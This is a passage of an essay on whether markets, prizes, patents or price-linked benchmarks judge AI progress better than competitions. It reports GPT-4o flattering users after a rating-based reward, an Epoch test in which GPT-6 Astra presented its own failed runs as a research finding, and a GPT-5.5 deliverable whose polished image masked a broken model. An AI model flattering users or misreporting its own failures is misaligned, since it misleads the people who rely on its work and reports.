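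Culliton and colleagues, several of whom work for companies that run contests, answer that entrants gain skills, a portfolio and sometimes a job, and that many say money is not their main reason for taking part. They also advise sponsors not to offer so little that they seem to be buying good work for pennies. The Heritage team's leader was proud of the result and keen to enter the next round, so the arrangement evidently suits some people. But it favors those with spare time and a salary from elsewhere, which narrows the range of outsiders a contest can attract. It also benefits sponsors, and CSET recommends contests to agencies because entrants carry most of the risk of failure.

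The last objection is that contests draw attention to whatever is easy to score. Prizes can shift attention. The Rethink Priorities review describes a study of 405 scientific awards for past work, in which prizewinning topics later attracted 40 per cent more publications than comparable topics. Another study found that researchers working close to a prizewinner's subject were cited less afterwards, except in fields that were already little cited. Neither study covered inducement prizes, but a cash reward for a particular score could plausibly have a similar effect.

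Organisers reply that they can choose better scores. For a 2020 contest on recommending products, the Chinese company Alibaba added a second score for rarely seen items, because programs aiming for overall accuracy tend to favour items that are already popular. Culliton and colleagues credit this second score with steering the 1,895 teams towards new methods. Alibaba could add it because the company already understood what overall accuracy left out. Netflix had no streaming customers in 2006, so it could hardly have written a score for them.

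## Would markets or economic value judge AI progress better than competitions do?

Once Netflix had streaming customers, it could see what they watched and change its service to suit them, without needing a score defined in advance. Someone who distrusts benchmarks might therefore prefer to judge AI by what people buy.

A company choosing a coding assistant can weigh accuracy, speed, price and ease of use together without a formula to combine them. Another company can weigh them differently and buy a different product, so two approaches can both survive, whereas a leaderboard has only one first place. A firm that misjudges its customers also loses money, so it has a strong reason to change course.

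The best-known version of this argument is the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1968 lecture, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*. He held that competition is useful only when nobody knows the outcome beforehand, and his examples included exams, sporting events and prizes for poems as well as markets. But a contest's organiser has to decide what counts as good before the entries arrive, while sellers in a market can offer things nobody asked for and learn from sales whether anyone wants them. Hayek admitted that nobody can test his theory in the cases that matter most, because they would already need to know the facts that competition is supposed to reveal.

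### What buyers do not pay for

Much useful research never becomes something its inventor can sell. Suppose an idea costs a company 100 to develop and is worth 60 to that company and to each of three rivals who can copy it. The idea is worth 240 in total, but the company would lose 40 by developing it. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2.2 per cent of the total value of their innovations since 1948. Most of the rest went to consumers.

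The value may also come long after the research. Yann LeCun built the neural network LeNet in 1989, and its descendant AlexNet won the ImageNet challenge 23 years later. A company that requires a 10 per cent annual return would value a dollar of profit 23 years ahead at 11 cents. A patent from 1989 would usually have expired by 2012.

Some benefits have no buyer. AlphaFold was trained on a public archive of protein structures, which laboratories filled over decades without charging future users.

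A sponsor can sometimes create the missing buyer. Kudymowa and colleagues describe advance market commitments, in which a donor promises to buy a fixed amount of a product at a fixed price. Developers earn money for each unit they supply, whereas a prize usually pays a single sum. Donors first tried this with a pneumococcal vaccine, and by one estimate the pilot cost $4,722 per child saved. But the vaccine already existed and the donors wanted to increase production, so the pilot does not show whether such a promise would lead anyone to invent something new.

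### Patents, prizes and contracts

In *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (1983), the economist Brian Wright compared patents, prizes and research contracts as ways to pay for research. A patent lets its owner charge a high price, so some people who would benefit from the invention go without it. Prizes and research contracts avoid this problem. The advantage of a patent is that its value rises with the value of the invention, which researchers may know much better than the government does.

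Patents can also attract too many competitors. Suppose an invention is worth 100, and each team that looks for it spends 5 and has an independent 10 per cent chance of success. A seventh team adds 5.3 to the expected value and an eighth adds only 4.8, so the best number of teams is seven. But if the winner gets a patent worth the full 100, teams will keep entering until there are 16, because each can still expect to win about 5.1.

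| | Expected value | Total cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 teams | 52.2 | 35 | 17.2 |
| 16 teams | 81.5 | 80 | 1.5 |

A sponsor who knew these numbers could contract with seven teams, or attract seven with a prize of about 67. A sponsor who did not know the invention's value could easily offer far too much or too little, and a patent might then do better despite its costs. Kudymowa and colleagues found no consensus among economists about when to choose prizes over patents or grants.

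*Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation* (Che, Iossa and Rey, 2021) studies a sponsor who needs someone to build an idea as well as invent it. The inventor may not be the cheapest builder, but a sponsor who always hires the cheapest gives people little reason to invent. In their model, the best scheme gives the inventor of a valuable idea an advantage in bidding for the contract to build it, and adds a cash prize only if the idea is valuable enough. If the idea is worth little, the inventor bids at a disadvantage. The Netflix Prize offered only cash. A contract to run the finished system at a fixed price would have given entrants a reason to care about running costs.

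### Benchmarks with prices attached

Several groups have tried to bring the market's judgement into benchmarks by building tests from paid work. For *SWE-Lancer* (2025), Miserendino, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI collected 1,488 software jobs that the company Expensify had posted on the freelance site Upwork, and that paid $1 million in total. About half the jobs involved writing code, from $50 repairs to a $32,000 feature, and automated tests graded the results. In the others, the model had to choose the best of several freelancers' proposals, and its answer counted as correct if it matched the original manager's choice.

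Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the first models tested, solved 26.2 per cent of the coding jobs in the public half of the benchmark and chose correctly in 44.9 per cent of the others. By the end of 2025, OpenAI's newest models were solving more than 70 per cent of the coding jobs.

These are real market prices, because Expensify raised its offer for jobs that nobody had managed to do. But the models sold no work. They faced the same kind of hidden tests as on SWE-bench, and the dollar total is a test score weighted by the price of each job.

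*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on work beyond software. It uses 240 finished projects, mostly by Upwork freelancers, such as product animations, floor plans and musical arrangements. By the freelancers' reports, the median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the mean was 28.9 hours and $633. The AI agent receives the client's brief and files. Human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a "reasonable client" would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

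The best rate was 2.5 per cent in October 2025. Under a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5 (38 of the 240 projects), 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5. Some of the increase came from better tools and larger budgets. Each project now had up to 24 hours, whereas the earliest tests had allowed one, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

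A real client would also consider what failed attempts cost. The evaluators allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. Suppose a client spends that much on an attempt and hires a freelancer whenever it fails. If Fable 5 succeeds 15.8 per cent of the time whatever the price of the project, trying it first saves money only on projects for which a freelancer would charge more than $150 / 0.158, or about $950. Cheaper attempts would lower that figure, and the cost of checking the work would raise it. Mazeika and colleagues calculate how much AI could reduce the total cost of the projects, but their formula leaves out the cost of failed attempts because it uses the lower of the freelancer's price and the cost of any successful AI attempt.

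GDPval has the weakest link to actual prices. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose 44 occupations from the nine industries that contribute most to US output, and had experienced professionals write 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a quote. Nobody bought these tasks, so the researchers calculated a value for each by multiplying the estimated time, seven hours on average, by the occupation's median hourly wage.

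For 220 of the tasks, experts compared a model's work with a professional's without being told which was which. In the first results, they rated 47.6 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as the professional's. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported the latest official scores of this kind, which were 84.9 per cent for GPT-5.5, 80.3 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) listed ratings from GDPval-AA, another organisation's version of the test, which put Claude Fable 5 at 1,760 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,748. Brand and Burnham explain that GDPval-AA uses an AI judge to compare models with each other, so it cannot show how they compare with people. In October OpenAI gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, as EconoTimes (2026) noted.

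| Test | Source of the prices | Who or what judges the work | Best result above |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | A company's payments to freelancers | Automated tests, or a manager's past choice | More than 70% of coding jobs |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelancers' reports of what they charged | People taking a client's point of view | 15.8% |
| GDPval | Estimated hours multiplied by a typical wage | Experts comparing two pieces of work | 84.9% |

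GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 84.9 per cent of comparisons in GDPval but on only 6.3 per cent of projects in the Remote Labor Index. Both benchmarks use paid kinds of work and compare AI output with a professional's. The results differ largely because GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, while the Remote Labor Index consists mostly of visual and audio work that took people about four times as long. Neither percentage estimates how much of the economy's work AI can do.

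The organisers still have to decide which kinds of value to count. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call it a mistake to choose tasks by their share of the economy, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields. Their benchmark, on which the best model scores only 12 per cent, covers fields such as chip design and quantitative trading but leaves out government, real estate and insurance. Hayek's main argument for markets, that nobody has to define the goal in advance, therefore does not apply to any of these tests.

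All these tests also leave out most of what happens between a client and a worker. The model receives complete instructions, works alone and submits one result. A client in a real market could ask questions, change the brief, request a revision or refuse to pay. Prices would change too. If a program could reliably do a $200 job for $5, competition would soon push the price well below $200, but the benchmark would still credit the program with $200.

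### Measuring what customers do

A test can avoid some of these problems by recording how people respond to AI in their own work. *CODEREVIEWBENCH* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) ranks tools that read the code changes programmers propose on the website GitHub and point out possible faults. It counts a tool's comment as useful if the programmer then acts on it. The benchmark collects new examples every day and has scored more than 500,000 proposed changes involving 18 tools.

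An AI judge matches the tool's comments to the programmer's later edits and replies. Precision P is the share of the tool's comments that the programmer acted on. Recall R is the share of the problems the programmer dealt with that the tool had pointed out. The default score combines them:

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

In spring 2026, Cubic's tool had the highest score, at 57.6, based on a precision of 75.5 per cent and a recall of 46.6 per cent. CodeRabbit had the highest recall, at 49.9 per cent.

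This comes closer to a market measure, because the programmers decide what matters to them and nobody writes an answer key. But it does not record what they pay, and they can act on a comment without benefiting from it. A tool that pointed out only spelling mistakes might have high precision. Programmers may also ignore a valid warning because they have more urgent work. In more than half of the cases, nobody did anything after the tool's review, and the default ranking leaves those cases out.

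Zhang and colleagues checked the results against a separate test, in which experts had listed the faults in 50 proposed changes. For the 11 tools in both, the rankings by precision largely agreed (rank correlation 0.69), but the rankings by F₁ did not (−0.05). The benchmark is therefore better evidence of whether a tool's comments are worth reading than of how many faults it misses.

The benchmark can also be gamed. Zhang and colleagues list five ways, including offering a tool mainly to projects whose programmers accept most suggestions, flooding reviews with easy comments, and creating projects that ignore a rival's advice. The researchers limit how much any one programmer and project can affect a score, and argue that large-scale manipulation would require changing how thousands of people behave. Two of them work for Greptile and Augment, whose tools the benchmark ranks. Vendors' own tests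 are worse in this respect. The paper reports that every vendor that publishes one comes first in it.

An employer can also test AI on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that staff at Epoch AI do regularly and graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 per cent of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes. In one experiment, Astra set a limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a discovery about the models it was studying. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard.

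Epoch removed one task, making simple charts, from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that work. An employer's decision to hand a task to AI is stronger evidence of progress than a percentage score, but removing such tasks from the test keeps scores low. Readers need to know which tasks were removed, or they may take the low scores as a lack of progress.

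OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November 2026, found that demand for freelance services was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more work. This is market evidence from actual spending, but it does not rank models. The larger budgets may reflect harder projects, greater value or enthusiasm for anything involving AI.

### Customers can reward the wrong thing

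Commercial success depends on what customers notice. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users found that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it believed this and other changes had together weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery.

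Before the release, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on a trial with a small share of users, which had gone well. The ratings probably reflected what people liked at the moment they read an answer, as votes on Chatbot Arena do. Someone who enjoys hearing that a business plan is brilliant may give the answer a thumbs-up but lose money on the plan a year later.

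The episode also shows that markets can correct a mistake quickly. Users complained publicly and OpenAI acted within days, whereas coding benchmarks kept faulty tasks for many months. But the correction was quick only because the flattery was obvious to users.

Other faults are much harder to notice. In one Remote Labor Index project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator and a crude, malformed 3D model that did not match it. A client who opened only the picture might have paid. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge also passed too many of GPT-5.5's projects: 17.9 per cent, when human evaluators passed 6.3 per cent.

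Many buyers who can't judge the quality of AI products themselves rely on benchmarks. A company's sales then depend partly on its scores, so they can't serve as an independent check on those scores.

### More code, but few more releases

Programmers' output shows how much the choice of commercial measure matters. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined the GitHub records of more than 100,000 programmers with data on their AI use. They matched programmers who adopted AI tools with similar ones who had not, and compared how their work changed. Commits, or saved changes to code, rose by 40 per cent with tools that complete lines of code, by 140 per cent once interactive agents were added, and by 180 per cent with autonomous agents as well.

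The gains were much smaller for finished work. According to MIT Sloan, programmers using AI started 50 per cent more projects and made 30 per cent more releases. Demirer and colleagues also found a moderate rise in new apps across four app stores, but no rise in total use.

They attribute this to the parts of the job that people still do, such as deciding what to build and checking whether it works. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. With equal weights, the standard formula is

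output = ((A⁻³ + H⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3)

where A is AI effort and H is human effort, both starting at 1. The exponent comes from 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises by 24 per cent, not far from the 30 per cent that the researchers observed. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26 per cent. This is a simplified calculation, but it shows why a large gain in one part of a job can produce a small gain overall.

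Counts of code changes are also easy to inflate. Suppose a company tells its developers to double their output with AI, and each then submits twice as many changes. If the share that the company later reverses does not rise, the developers are not simply submitting more broken code. But they could have met the target by splitting each large change into two small ones, which the reversal rate would not reveal.

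Even without such tricks, the measures give different results. Someone who counted the commits that Demirer and colleagues recorded would conclude that AI had nearly tripled programmers' output, but would find a modest improvement by counting releases and none by looking at total app use. People have limited time, though, so a better app may replace an old one without increasing total use. App store data would also leave out any app used only inside one company.

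### Do markets avoid groupthink?

Investors can back an approach before it wins any competitions. A company with patient investors can spend five years on a method that starts 20 points behind on a benchmark, which a researcher who needs a record score to publish can't do. LeCun left Meta to found an investor-funded company that is developing an alternative to large language models.

Customers with different needs also support some variety. In the code review rankings, 10 of the 15 tools placed in the top five on at least one of five measures, because some tools comment rarely but accurately while others try to catch more faults. But many products that look different to customers rely on the same few language models.

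AI companies also copy each other quickly. OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. Within six months, DeepSeek, Google, Anthropic and xAI had all released models that worked similarly. Copying the method was rational because it was a good one, but it meant that companies with different customers and investors were soon working on much the same thing.

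Investors may follow one another even when each is thinking carefully. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed how in a 1992 paper on what they called informational cascades. Suppose investors choose one after another between two approaches, and each has private evidence that points to the better one 60 per cent of the time. If the first two choose the same approach, the third should follow them even if the third investor's own evidence points the other way, because it is outnumbered two to one. Everyone after that reasons the same way, so their choices reveal none of their private evidence.

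The first two investors are both wrong 16 per cent of the time and both right 36 per cent. If they disagree, the process effectively starts again, so the crowd settles on the worse approach 31 per cent of the time (0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36)). If 100 investors chose independently, the majority would be wrong less than 3 per cent of the time.

Investment managers also have career reasons to follow the crowd. Scharfstein and Stein argued in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) that a manager's failure is more likely to be put down to bad luck than incompetence if other managers failed the same way. Prices can discourage herding, since shares in a neglected company are cheap and an investor who is right about it earns more. But that investor may have to wait years for the return, and needs clients who will wait too.

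Markets therefore do not avoid groupthink. But one wealthy investor can fund an unpopular method without persuading a committee or meeting a benchmark, which may be enough for work on it to continue. The other advantage of markets is that failure costs money, but this works slowly while investors are willing to cover the losses.

### Which research suits which institution

Market success is a good measure of an AI product when users can soon tell whether it works, as programmers can with a coding assistant meant to save them time. It is much less reliable when the product's mistakes take years to appear or harm someone other than the buyer.

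Patents suit inventions, such as drugs, that rivals could copy and whose value the inventor knows better than anyone else. They suit methods of training AI models less well, because the inventor may never find out that a competitor is using the method.

Prizes and competitions suit goals that a sponsor can recognise but does not know how to reach, such as driverless vehicles, protein structures and unsolved mathematical problems. If the sponsor knows which few teams can do the work, or if every attempt is expensive, it can use contracts to avoid paying for too many attempts. An advance market commitment suits a product that the sponsor can describe and wants people to use, but that its intended users can't afford.

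Grants suit work whose result nobody can specify or sell, including basic theory, public datasets and methods that don't yet perform as well as the leading ones. The weakness of grants is that funders must choose recipients without scores or sales to guide them, as DARPA's managers did when they watched speakers for signs of nervousness.

A line of research may need several of these institutions at different stages. From 2004, when neural networks were unfashionable, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research funded a programme led by Geoffrey Hinton that included LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. AlexNet's win in the 2012 ImageNet contest convinced other researchers that neural networks worked. In 2013 Google bought the small company that Hinton had founded with AlexNet's other two creators, and businesses began paying for much of the later research.
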